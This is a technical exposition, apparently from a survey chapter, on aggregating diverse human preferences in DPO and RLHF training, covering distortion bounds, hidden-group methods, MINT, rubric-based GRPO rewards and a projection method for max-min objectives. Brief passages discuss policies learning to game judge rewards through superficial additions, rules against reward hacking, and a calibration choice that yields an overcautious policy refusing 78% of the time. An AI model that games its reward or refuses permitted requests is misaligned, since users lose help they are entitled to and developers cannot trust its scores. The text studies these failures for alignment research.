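The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it narrowly beats each of the others, winning 50.3% of comparisons, because two of the three types of reader prefer it. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO would produce all three lengths almost equally often, whereas the best policy for the average reward produces the medium summary only 26% of the time. In this case DPO loses nearly all the information about what readers want, which matters more than the slight reversal in the ranking.

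The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. Suppose one group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. It narrowly beats the first in direct comparisons, but the first beats the third more often than the second does. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks the second response highest. If the third makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first highest. Gopalan and colleagues found a similar dependence on sampling when the policy could not express the reward. In this example the policy can express any reward, and the dependence arises because no single reward fits the data.

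Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether real opinions differ in this way. One survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, and inferred each group's reward for each of the four answers from how often the group chose it. With uniform sampling, the Borda count ranks the third answer first, although it is the second or third favourite in every group. The average reward ranks "not at all likely" first. Shifting 20% of the sampling probability between the answers changes the Borda winner.

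Some change in sampling alters the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 survey questions, and the winner in 136. But in most questions, the Borda count and the average reward give the same ranking. The surveys also asked people about themselves, so they are weak evidence about how often pooled judgements of a language model's answers would go wrong.

### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use *distortion* to measure how far a trained policy falls short. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the policy's average utility. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(b(u(y) − u(y′))), where a larger b makes the person more likely to choose the response with higher utility.

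With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below (b/2)(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)), which is close to b/2 when b is large. At b = 10, a policy may therefore achieve only a fifth of the possible average utility. The proof uses a small minority that gives one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, and a majority that gives the special response 0 and all others a tiny positive utility. If the minority is the right size, every comparison in the pooled data is equally likely to go either way. The special response has by far the highest average utility, but no method can identify it from these comparisons.

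*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound exactly. It searches for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy within the same KL distance of the reference. DPO has higher distortion, at least about b and at most of order b² without a KL limit. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in b.

The exponential case requires a response that is common in the comparisons but that the reference policy almost never produces. DPO then fits comparisons involving that response well and comparisons among the other responses poorly, although the policy has to choose among those other responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can be that large when the reference policy generates the compared responses, a more natural setting. The distortion ratio also depends on where utility is zero. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities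 would bring the ratio below 2 in every case without changing any comparison.

### What anonymous comparisons leave open

A better loss function cannot solve the problem by itself. A pooled rate of 61% fits the two groups with gaps of 3 and −1, whose average is 1. It also fits a population in which everyone has a gap of 0.45, and one in which 90% prefer the first response by 0.75 and 10% prefer the second by 10. In that last population the average is −0.33, so the second response should rank higher.

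Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. In one proof, they multiply everyone's rewards by a large number γ and add indifferent people until the original population is only 1/γ of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but almost everyone now chooses at random. However many comparisons an algorithm uses, some population with those average rewards would require more.

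A developer can get further by assuming, as Aouad and colleagues do, that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. The response with the higher average then wins more than half of the comparisons, so a model can identify it by predicting the majority's choice for each pair. Their sign estimator does this by replacing the usual log loss with one that counts wrong predictions. In tests with simulated people based on real users, its predictions differed from the population's average preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard reward learning.

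The symmetry assumption holds for two equal-sized groups with gaps of 3 and −1. It fails when a small minority finds a response offensive, which may be when a developer most needs the average. In general, the estimator also recovers only which response is better, not by how much, and a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on both. In linear models, it recovers the relative sizes of the gaps but not their overall scale.

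Response times may also provide information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger. If everyone has the same threshold for deciding, choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even when each anonymous person makes only one choice. The method worked on synthetic data and in an experiment where people chose between outcomes at different times. Standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times, and people would spend much of that time reading when the answers are long.

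Repeated questions also help. The reward gap of a person who chooses the first response with probability p is

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here p^k is the probability that the person chooses the first response k times in a row, so d repetitions are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias. For the two groups with gaps of 3 and −1, ten repetitions give an expected estimate of 0.73, compared with the true average of 1. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repetitions needed to rank options by average utility grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference between two averages. But even a few repetitions can be hard to get. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare models, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000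 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Two answers from the same person

Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that needs only pairs of comparisons by the same person. Let m be the average reward difference between two responses and V its variance across people. A Taylor expansion gives

average of σ(Δr) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V.

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. With gaps of 3 and −1, m is 1 and V is 4. The first response wins 61% of comparisons, but the first term alone gives 73%, and both terms together give 55%. If the developer knew V exactly, fitting the corrected formula to 61% would give a gap of about 1.4. That is closer to m than DPO's estimate of 0.45, but the error is still large because the expansion is accurate only when people disagree mildly.

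Pairs of answers from the same person show how much people differ. In the example, one person answering the same question twice would choose the first response both times in 49% of cases, while two people drawn separately would both choose it in 37%. The difference is the variance of the choice probability, which the developer can use to estimate V. The dataset doesn't need repeated questions, because the developer can train a separate network to predict any two answers from the same person, then give it the same question twice. The correction is therefore reward-free, though it needs a second model. Shirali and colleagues also prove that a broad class of standard estimators cannot recover V from anonymous data.

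They tested the correction in a small simulation with three equally common types of user. The policy that was best on average across users mostly gave the two outer types' favourite responses. DPO preferred the middle type's favourite, whereas the corrected loss matched the best policy in favouring the outer types' responses.

### When every group labels every pair

If the developer knows all the groups and collects one label from each for every pair, a direct loss can find the best policy for the average reward. However, it uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree.

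When all n groups choose the same response, the odds that it is the first one are the product of the groups' individual odds. Under Bradley-Terry, the logarithm of that product is the sum of the groups' reward gaps, or n times the average gap. Shirali and colleagues therefore apply the DPO loss to the unanimous pairs and multiply the policy's implicit reward gap by n. For example, two groups with reward gaps of 3 and −1 agree on 29% of pairs. When they agree, they choose the first response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2. Dividing by the number of groups gives 1, the true average.

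The other 71% of the labels go unused, and this share grows with the number of groups. Ten nearly indifferent groups all agree on about one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss of this kind can use the pairs on which the groups disagree.

To see why, suppose the loss has one term per pair, and each term depends on how the groups voted and on the policy's implicit reward gap. At the correct gap, the average slope of the loss must be zero, whatever the groups' rewards are. Let a_i be the odds that group i chooses the second response. The probability of a voting pattern, divided by the probability that every group chooses the first response, is the product of a_i over the groups that chose the second. The correct gap depends only on the product of all the a_i.

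If the individual odds vary while that overall product stays fixed, the correct gap and the relative probabilities of the two unanimous patterns stay the same. But the relative probability of each split pattern changes in a different way, so the average slope can remain zero only if the slope for every split pattern is zero. A split vote then adds the same loss for every policy, so the policy learns nothing from it.

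A pair of groups with gaps of (3, −1) has the same average gap as a pair with gaps of (1, 1), so a correct loss has to give the same answer for both, even though their votes differ. Unanimous votes favour the first response by e² to 1 in both cases. With gaps of (3, −1), 71% of votes are split, and in almost all of these the first group prefers the first response and the second group prefers the second. With gaps of (1, 1), 39% are split, equally in both directions.

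The theorem assumes equally large groups, Bradley-Terry choices and a loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under π and π_ref. Shirali and colleagues state it for at least four groups, but the argument above also covers two and three.

They conclude that a developer who wants to use all the labels has to give up direct training. They propose instead to fit a reward model for each group, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons by that average and run DPO. But the theorem covers only a single loss for a single policy. A developer can also train one DPO policy on each group's labels and multiply the policies with equal weights, which uses every label and needs no reward model.

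Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-vote loss with Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, relabelled by three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The policy's implicit rewards agreed with the true average in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. A reward model that ignored the types reached 89.6%, so DPO's other weaknesses reduced accuracy far more here than pooling did. The researchers also drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so they did not measure how much discarding data would reduce accuracy.

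### Inferring hidden groups

When a dataset shows which comparisons came from the same person but not which group the person belongs to, a developer can try to infer the groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this with EM-DPO, a method they first proposed in 2024. It starts with K copies of the model, one for each supposed type of annotator, and repeats two steps:

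1. For each annotator, it computes the probability of belonging to each type from how well that type's policy predicts the annotator's choices.
2. It trains each policy with DPO on all the comparisons, weighting each annotator's comparisons by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.

The procedure does not train a reward model, and it estimates what share of people belong to each type. Raising each type's finished policy to the power of that type's share, then multiplying the results, would target the average reward.

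Chidambaram and colleagues instead aim to minimise the largest *regret* across types. A type's regret is how far its average reward falls below what its own policy would achieve. Like the shortfall in the Tchebycheff rule, regret does not depend on the unknown offsets. On survey data from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 under their final policy and 3.18 under ordinary DPO.

The types can be impossible to identify if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose half the population gives three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. The pooled comparisons between any two responses then split evenly, as they would if everybody were indifferent. But if each person picks a favourite from the three, the second response gets 12% of the choices, whereas indifferent people would choose it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem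 from econometrics showing that, with linear rewards and sufficiently varied responses, a single choice among three options per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences.

The practical gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. In one test, two simulated personalities had exactly opposite preferences and each user made a single choice. EM-DPO predicted the preferences of these two types with 58% accuracy when users chose among three options, and with 52% and 55% when they chose between two. Policies trained with knowledge of the users' true types reached 76% and 77%. In the survey data, where each simulated user answered 32 questions, EM-DPO's accuracy was within three percentage points of ordinary DPO's for every country, although it separated chosen from rejected answers by wider margins. These scores also use the best trained policy for each group, and a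 deployed system would have to identify that policy.

The number of types is another assumption, since real preferences probably vary continuously. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers whether apparent disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or neutral judgements that a forced choice hides. If everyone finds two answers equally good, annotators who must pick one will still split, and a method that looks for hidden groups could mistake their indifference for two groups with opposing preferences.

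## Applying the non-linear rule before DPO, with explicit scores

Many of the difficulties so far arise because annotators say only which response is better. If a developer can give every response a numerical score on each objective, a simple recipe works for any rule that combines the scores of one response:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt and score them on every objective.
2. Combine each response's scores with the chosen rule.
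3. Label the response with the higher combined score as the preferred one.
4. Run ordinary DPO on the labelled pairs.

DPO needs no change because the combined score is one fixed number per response. The scores still have to come from a reward model or a judge (usually another language model given written instructions), but the developer needs it only to build the dataset, before DPO starts.

### What the labels and scores decide

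A label records which combined score is higher, but not by how much. In the three-response example, if the response with the higher minimum always wins, C beats A and B in every pair. DPO then pushes C's probability towards 1, although the best policy for the minimum gives it only 58%. A developer can fix this by sampling the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, under which C's one-point lead means it beats A only 73% of the time.

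With fixed labels, the rule affects DPO only when it changes which response wins. The harmonic mean gives A and B 1.6 each instead of 1, but C still wins, so DPO receives the same labels. How far the policy moves then depends on β, the length of training and the choice of pairs, not on the gaps between scores.

The judge's scores also set a zero point for each objective, which comparisons don't determine. If the judge's instructions led it to give higher scores on one objective, a different response could have the highest minimum score, so whoever writes the instructions helps to decide the outcome.

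Even a sum depends on the scale of the scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how much higher a judge scores responses that truly satisfy a criterion than responses that do not. For a Mistral-7B judge, this difference averaged 22 points, with a standard deviation across criteria of about 9, so criteria with equal weights had unequal influence. Rescaling the scores to make the differences equal reduced the share of response sets ranked entirely correctly from 75% to 70%, partly because it magnified the judge's errors on some criteria. Capping each criterion's effect on the score gap between two responses worked better.

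### MINT: choosing pairs by the weaker score

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to two kinds of conversation, using the minimum of two scores as the non-linear rule. In emotional support, the scores measured practical help and emotional quality. In price negotiation, they measured how well the seller's reply advanced a good deal and how warm its language was.

The reference policy wrote eight candidate replies for each of the agent's turns in 300 conversations. To make the candidates differ, temporary instructions pushed some towards the task and others towards rapport. A frozen Llama-3.1-8B model scored every candidate from 0 to 1 on both objectives. Its instructions for scoring practical help included example scores of about 0.15 for a bare question, 0.5 for a generic suggestion and 0.9 for a specific step that suits the user's situation. Different examples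 could have changed which candidates won.

MINT takes the candidate with the highest minimum score as the chosen response and the one with the lowest minimum score as the rejected response. It breaks ties by the sum of the scores and drops pairs whose minimums differ by less than 0.25. It then runs standard DPO once, on 1,956 pairs for emotional support and 725 for negotiation.

MINT can reject a perfectly balanced response, although Tu and colleagues describe the rejected response as the most lopsided candidate. Given one reply with scores of (0.1, 0.1) and another with (0.2, 0.9), MINT would reject the first because its minimum is lower. The minimum favours responses that are better overall as well as more even ones.

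The table shows the average of each reply's lower score. In the single-reply tests, which covered 406 turns of emotional support and 103 of negotiation, every policy answered the same human-written conversations. In the multi-turn tests, each policy held 30 whole conversations with a simulated partner.

| Test | Compared with | Comparison model | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, single replies | Fine-tuned model | 0.37 | 0.64 |
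| Negotiation, single replies | Base model | 0.583 | 0.657 |
| Emotional support, ten turns | Fine-tuned model | 0.147 | 0.292 |
| Emotional support, ten turns | Base model | 0.315 | 0.292 |
| Negotiation, eight turns | Base model | 0.496 | 0.496 |

In the single-reply tests, both scores rose and the gap between them narrowed, from 0.26 to 0.16 in emotional support and from 0.177 to 0.135 in negotiation. The multi-turn results are weaker. MINT stayed well ahead of the fine-tuned model, whose replies had become terse and cold by the end of its conversations. In emotional support, MINT began 0.33 ahead of the base model but had lost its lead by the fifth turn. In negotiation, only its lead on the first turn was statistically significant.

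Tu and colleagues conclude that MINT helps in proportion to how unbalanced the reference policy is, and keeps helping for as long as the imbalance lasts. Their figures do not fit this conclusion well. In emotional support, the fine-tuned model's average gap between the two scores was 0.38 on the first turn but only 0.20 over all ten, because both scores became low. In negotiation, the base model's gap grew from 0.22 to 0.29 while MINT's advantage disappeared. A simpler explanation is that MINT helped most where the reference policy was worst.

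The experiments also lack the most important control, a policy trained on pairs selected by the sum. Tu and colleagues compared MINT only with the base model, the fine-tuned model and human replies. Training on the best and worst of eight candidates would probably improve both scores under many aggregation rules, so the results do not show that the minimum is better than the sum. Tu and colleagues could have added the control with little extra work, because they had stored all the candidates' scores and could have formed new pairs without running the judge again.

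The same judge selected the training pairs and evaluated the result, which favours a policy that has learned the judge's quirks. In emotional support, the judge was also the policy's starting model. The claim that MINT is more balanced than human supporters therefore depends on the judgements of one small model. Small, exploratory Stanford course projects have tried related Chebyshev variants, which also focus on the worst objective.

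### Fitting a reward for each group

Labelling pairs in advance does not work for a rule that combines average rewards, because the value of a response depends on the policy's other responses. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a reward for each group, instead of using DPO, and searching directly for the policy that maximises the Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian welfare of the groups' average rewards.

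Their data are comparisons that record which group each came from. They assume that each reward is linear in known features of the prompt and response, and that the groups' preferences differ in only a few shared ways, so one group's comparisons help to estimate the other groups' rewards. With limited data, a range of rewards remains plausible for every group. The algorithm rates each policy by the lowest welfare it could have within those ranges and picks the policy with the highest rating. This makes it less likely to pick a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

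With n comparisons per group, the upper bound on the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound has the same form for all three welfare rules, so in this analysis the amount of data needed scales no worse for a non-linear rule than for a plain average.

Zhong and colleagues use an example with three responses to illustrate the benefit of keeping groups separate. Half the population gives them rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons are tied, but with separate rewards the Nash and egalitarian rules both pick the middle response.

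This choice depends on restricting policies to deterministic ones, which always give the same response to a given prompt. Without this restriction, a coin flip between the two extreme responses would also give each group an average of ½. Even a deterministic policy can favour one group on one prompt and the other group on the next, so it may not compromise on every prompt.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in simulations with three prompts, nine responses and 24 groups, which were small enough to check all 729 deterministic policies. The method came closer to the best Nash welfare than pooling the groups or fitting each one alone. The search is much harder for a language model because it has too many possible policies to list.

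### Non-linear rewards in reinforcement learning

When the rule applies to each response, a developer can use the combined score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm needs only a number for each response it samples. GRPO, for example, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Unlike fixed labels, these scaled rewards preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every combined score, but not one added to a single objective's score before the rule is applied.

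Raising the average combined score can lower the average reward on individual objectives. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a small training step raises an objective's average reward if that reward covaries positively with the combined score across the policy's responses, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. In the three-response example, the minimum has a covariance of −1/9 with each objective under the uniform policy. Moving to the best policy for the minimum therefore lowers both average rewards from 2.33 to 2.21, so a developer who monitored only those averages would think training had failed, even though the average minimum rises from 1.33 to 1.58.

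Lu and Jiang also compared nine ways of combining objectives while training small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. With two Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell at least ten percentage points from its peak under every method, including a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule, except one that failed to learn. With a Qwen3 model, only the weighted sum caused one objective to decline while another improved. The choice of rule can therefore matter, but its effect depends heavily on the model.

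*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes the control missing from MINT, since it keeps the scoring criteria fixed and changes only how the reward combines them. The experiment used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. The usual reward adds the weights of the criteria that the answer meets. The alternative divides the list into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each group's score is therefore the minimum of its yes-or-no verdicts, but the reward still adds up the group scores.

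The evaluation scored answers on coverage, using detailed criteria like those in training, and on appropriateness, using separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
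| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten as one all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The weighted sum rewarded superficial additions. Before training, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised an answer's weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points but lowered its reward under all-or-nothing grouping by 0.3. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

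This is good evidence against adding up separate criteria, but weaker evidence for the minimum. One overall score for the whole list did slightly better than the all-or-nothing groups, and a version with partial credit reached 36.3, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. Putting every criterion into one group also weakened training. For about two thirds of the prompts, all the sampled answers earned the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them. All the trained models in the table remained less appropriate than the untrained one.

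A softer approach is to multiply scores. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained a search assistant for the social platform RedNote with a reward that multiplies a weighted average of qualities such as conciseness by a smoothed geometric mean of essential requirements such as factual accuracy. An exact geometric mean would be zero if any requirement scored zero, but the smoothing keeps it positive. If there were six essential requirements, an answer that failed one completely and fully met the others would keep 46% of its reward.

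Compared with a weighted sum of the same scores, this reward raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 0.971 to 0.984 and the score for correct format from 0.973 to 0.993. Basic answer quality fell slightly. The largest gain, from 0.586 to 0.709, was in handling evidence, which was not one of the essential requirements. The scores came from the reward system used in training, but human experts also favoured the new policy in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries. In a live test, users repeated their searches 2.8% less often. That test compared the assistant with a supervised model, so it does not show how much the non-linear rule contributed.

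Other systems use a hard cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) does the same for any violation of its rules against reward hacking. Hard cut-offs can make training less stable. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), rewards that applied a length penalty only above a quality threshold produced overly short answers and did worse than smooth multiplication. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, uses the geometric mean as a continuous approximation of the minimum.

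All these products depend on a meaningful zero. A judge can supply one if its instructions define zero as complete failure, but a reward model trained on comparisons cannot. For learned rewards, the reference responses used by Wang and colleagues can address this problem. Their sum of log-probabilities did better than a sum of the raw rewards, including when the policy stayed close to π_ref. They attribute the gain close to π_ref mainly to requiring a response to do well on both objectives, since a policy that close has little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models.

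A non-linear training step can serve a linear aim. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty for harming one objective when the others gain enough, to help training escape poor compromises. The aim is still a weighted sum, and the adjustment temporarily protects the losing objective less, whereas a max-min rule would protect it more.

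## Reaching a non-linear goal through a sequence of weighted sums

When a developer applies a concave rule, such as the minimum, to average rewards, some weighted sum has the same best policy, but the developer doesn't know its weights in advance. Xiong and Singh's projection method searches for them by solving one weighted-sum problem, checking how far the resulting policy is from the developer's goal, shifting weight towards the objectives that fall short, and solving again. If the developer already has a trained policy for each objective, they can use the product formula to solve every round without further training.

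### Turning the rule into a target

With two objectives, we can draw each policy as a point on a plane, with average helpfulness on the horizontal axis and average harmlessness on the vertical one. The developer picks a level c and accepts any point where the rule F gives at least c. These points form the *target set*

W = {v : F(v) ≥ c}.

For a weighted sum, W is everything on one side of a straight line. For the minimum, it is a quadrant with its corner at (c, c), and for the geometric mean, it is a region with a smooth, curved edge. The aggregation rule is concave, so W is convex and every point outside it has exactly one nearest point inside it.

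The arrow from the policy's point to that nearest point gives the policy's shortfall on each objective, and the method sets the weights in proportion to these shortfalls. If the policy falls short by 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Where the edge of W is smooth, the arrow meets it at a right angle, so the weights are proportional to the slopes of F at the nearest point.

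One round has four steps:

1. Average the points of all the policies found so far.
2. Find the point of W nearest to that average.
3. Rescale the components of the arrow between them so that they sum to 1.
4. Find the best policy for the weighted sum with those weights, and add its point to the average.

Only the fourth step involves a language model. The other steps are geometric calculations with one dimension per objective, which a computer can do almost instantly.

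### Three rounds with numbers

In the three-response example, we set β = 1 and c = 2.5, which is slightly out of reach, and use the geometric mean as the rule. We subtract the KL penalty from each average reward. Since the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum of the results is the usual RLHF objective for the weighted reward.

The sequence starts with the policy that is best for helpfulness alone. Its average rewards are 3.65 for helpfulness and 1.24 for harmlessness, and its penalty is 0.57, so its point is (3.07, 0.67). The nearest point of W is (3.59, 1.74), which is 0.52 higher on helpfulness and 1.07 higher on harmlessness. These differences give weights of 0.33 and 0.67. The best policy for these weights produces B, the refusal, 58% of the time, and its point is (1.70, 2.83).

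| Round | Weight on helpfulness | New policy's point | Average so far | Geometric mean of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (3.07, 0.67) | (3.07, 0.67) | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.33 | (1.70, 2.83) | (2.38, 1.75) | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0.45 | (2.17, 2.53) | (2.31, 2.01) | 2.16 |

The fourth round would use a weight of 0.47. The weights are approaching 0.5, which is correct because the example treats the two objectives symmetrically. The geometric mean of the average is approaching 2.36, the best possible value.

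Subtracting the penalty from each average can give a different result from subtracting it once from the combined score. The two agree for the minimum, because lowering both averages by the same amount lowers their minimum by that amount. With other power means, lowering unequal averages by the same amount lowers the combined score by more than that amount, so the penalty has a larger effect and the policy stays closer to π_ref.

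### Choosing the level

If the level c is the highest value that any policy can achieve, the policy nearest to W is also the best policy under the rule. If c is lower, the search can stop at the first policy that reaches it, even if better ones exist.

A level that is much too high causes a different problem, because the method then minimises a distance that is not part of the max-min rule. Suppose the achievable averages are those with v₁ + 2v₂ ≤ 6. The best minimum is 2, at (2, 2). If the developer asks for both averages to be at least 4, the nearest achievable point is (2.8, 1.6), where the minimum is only 1.6. Raising v₂ by one unit here means lowering v₁ by two, so the method gets closer to the target by favouring v₁. With a level of 2.1, the nearest point is (2.04, 1.98), which is close to (2, 2). A developer who wants the true max-min policy can start with a modest level and raise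 it until the method can no longer reach it.

### How fast it converges

Suppose some policy can reach W. Let D_T be the distance from W to the average of the first T points, and let M be the largest distance between any new point and the nearest point of W used to choose its weights. Then

D_T ≤ M/√T.

To see why, draw the line through the nearest point at a right angle to the arrow. All of W lies on or beyond this line, and so does at least one achievable point. The new policy has the highest weighted sum of any policy, so its point also lies on or beyond the line. Adding this point to the average therefore pulls the average towards W, apart from some sideways movement, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

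(t+1)² D_{t+1}² ≤ t² D_t² + M².

Each round adds at most M² to the right-hand side, so T² D_T² is at most T M², which gives the bound above. If W cannot be reached, we can enlarge it by the smallest achievable distance. This leaves the directions of the arrows unchanged, and D_T exceeds that smallest distance by at most a similar constant divided by √T.

This argument assumes that the developer knows the rewards. When the method also has to learn them from comparisons, estimation errors add to the distance. Xiong and Singh prove that their framework has sublinear regret, meaning that the total shortfall over all rounds grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

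The guarantee concerns the average over rounds. A developer can match or beat that average by picking one of the policies at random for each response, but this may not give the behaviour they had in mind. Suppose the rule is the minimum, c is 1.8, and the first policy is at (3.07, 0.67). Only harmlessness falls short, so the second policy is the best one for harmlessness alone, at (0.67, 3.07). The average is now (1.87, 1.87), which meets the target, but the developer gets it by flipping a coin between two one-sided policies. The coin flip produces C, the partial answer, only 11% of the time. Using the last policy alone would avoid the coin flip, but here that policy is optimised for harmlessness alone.

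### A π_ref too many

The fourth step can use the product formula from the section on weighted sums. Because the weights sum to 1, the formula has no separate factor of π_ref.

In their preprint of February 2025, Xiong and Singh give the formula without π_ref in the introduction and the appendix, but include an extra factor of π_ref in the section that presents the algorithms. The version without it is correct, so code based on that section should omit the factor. The factor makes no difference in the three-response example, because π_ref is uniform there. But if π_ref gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the correct policy with equal weights gives B 83% of the time, and the extra factor raises that to 98%.

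### The version without reward models

The method needs the rewards for two steps, finding the best policy for a weighted sum and locating that policy's point. In their reward-free version, Xiong and Singh use policy probabilities instead of rewards in both steps. They train a policy for each objective with the DPO loss on that objective's comparisons. They also borrow an exploration term and an assumption about a baseline from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for a single reward.

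The exploration term deals with uncertainty about the reward function, since many reward functions can fit a limited set of comparisons almost equally well. When the developer can collect new comparisons during training, Mei and colleagues favour the reward function whose best policy would have the highest value. The policy then tries responses that might be good, and annotators' judgements correct the estimate if those responses are not good. When the dataset is fixed, no new judgements can correct the estimate, so the method reverses the term's sign and favours reward functions whose best policies would have lower values.

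The value of the best policy is the average of β log Z(x), which normally has to come from a sum over all responses. Mei and colleagues avoid that sum by fixing the average reward of a *calibration policy* π_base at zero. The reward of any response is its implicit reward plus β log Z(x). Averaging this equation over the responses of π_base makes the left side zero, so

value of the best policy = −β E_base[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

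A developer can estimate the right side by sampling from π_base and running two models on the samples. In the three-response example with a uniform π_base, it equals 0.74 for helpfulness. This matches the direct calculation, which subtracts the average helpfulness of π_base, 2.33, from the value of 3.07. Optimism therefore means making the typical responses of π_base less likely, and pessimism means making them more likely.

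Mei and colleagues tested optimism on a simulated problem with ten possible responses. Averaged over 50 runs, it lost slightly more reward than plain fitting in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. For rewards that are linear in d features, they prove that the total regret after T rounds is at most of order

e^(2B + B/β) √(κ d T),

up to logarithmic factors, where B limits the size of the reward parameters and κ is the largest ratio between π_base and π_ref. With a fixed dataset of N comparisons that covers the relevant responses, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√N. These results show how the error falls as data accumulate but not how large it is in practice. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor alone is about 163,000.

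With several objectives, the exploration term is harder to compute. The value is that of the best policy for the weighted sum, which is a product of the single-objective policies divided by a normalising sum. Because the exploration term uses one response at a time, the normalising sum does not cancel as it does in DPO. A developer would have to estimate its effect by sampling from the combined policy. The procedure remains reward-free but is less simple than DPO.

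### The baseline assumption

Policy ratios also give the average rewards. Xiong and Singh assume that every reward has the same known average C under a base policy. If π_i is the best policy for objective i, the average of that reward under any other policy π is

E_π[r_i] = C + β E_π[log(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − β E_base[log(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The two partition-function terms cancel because both averages run over the same prompts. For the equally weighted policy in the example, the average implicit reward for helpfulness is −0.69, compared with −0.74 under the uniform base policy. The difference is 0.05, and adding C = 2.33 gives 2.38, the correct average.

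For the single reward of Mei and colleagues, fixing the average only sets the zero point, which does not affect the best policy. With several rewards, fixing the averages means assuming that the base policy is as helpful as it is harmless, which no comparison of two responses can confirm or refute.

The choice of base policy can therefore decide the result, sometimes in the opposite direction from what a developer would want. For example, π_ref could stay uniform while the base policy is a cautious model that refuses (response B) 80% of the time and gives A and C 10% of the time each. Its average rewards are 1.4 for helpfulness and 3.5 for harmlessness. Calibration treats these averages as equal, which lowers harmlessness by 2.1 points relative to helpfulness and makes it look scarce. The max-min policy then puts 89% of the weight on harmlessness and refuses 78% of the time, so it is almost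 as overcautious as the base policy.

Such a base policy is quite plausible. Mei and colleagues suggest using π_ref or the dataset's chosen responses as the base. A reference model already fine-tuned for safety may well refuse too often. The chosen responses are no better, because harmlessness and helpfulness comparison datasets favour different kinds of answer.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the assumption in the single-reward method by measuring a policy's value as its improvement over the calibration policy, so that any prompt-dependent offset cancels. With several objectives, this leaves the max-min calculation unchanged but makes the underlying judgement clearer. The developer has to believe only that equal improvements over the base policy are equally valuable, not that the base policy is equally good on every objective. That is a reasonable aim if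 the base policy already strikes an acceptable balance, but a poor one if training is meant to correct an imbalance.

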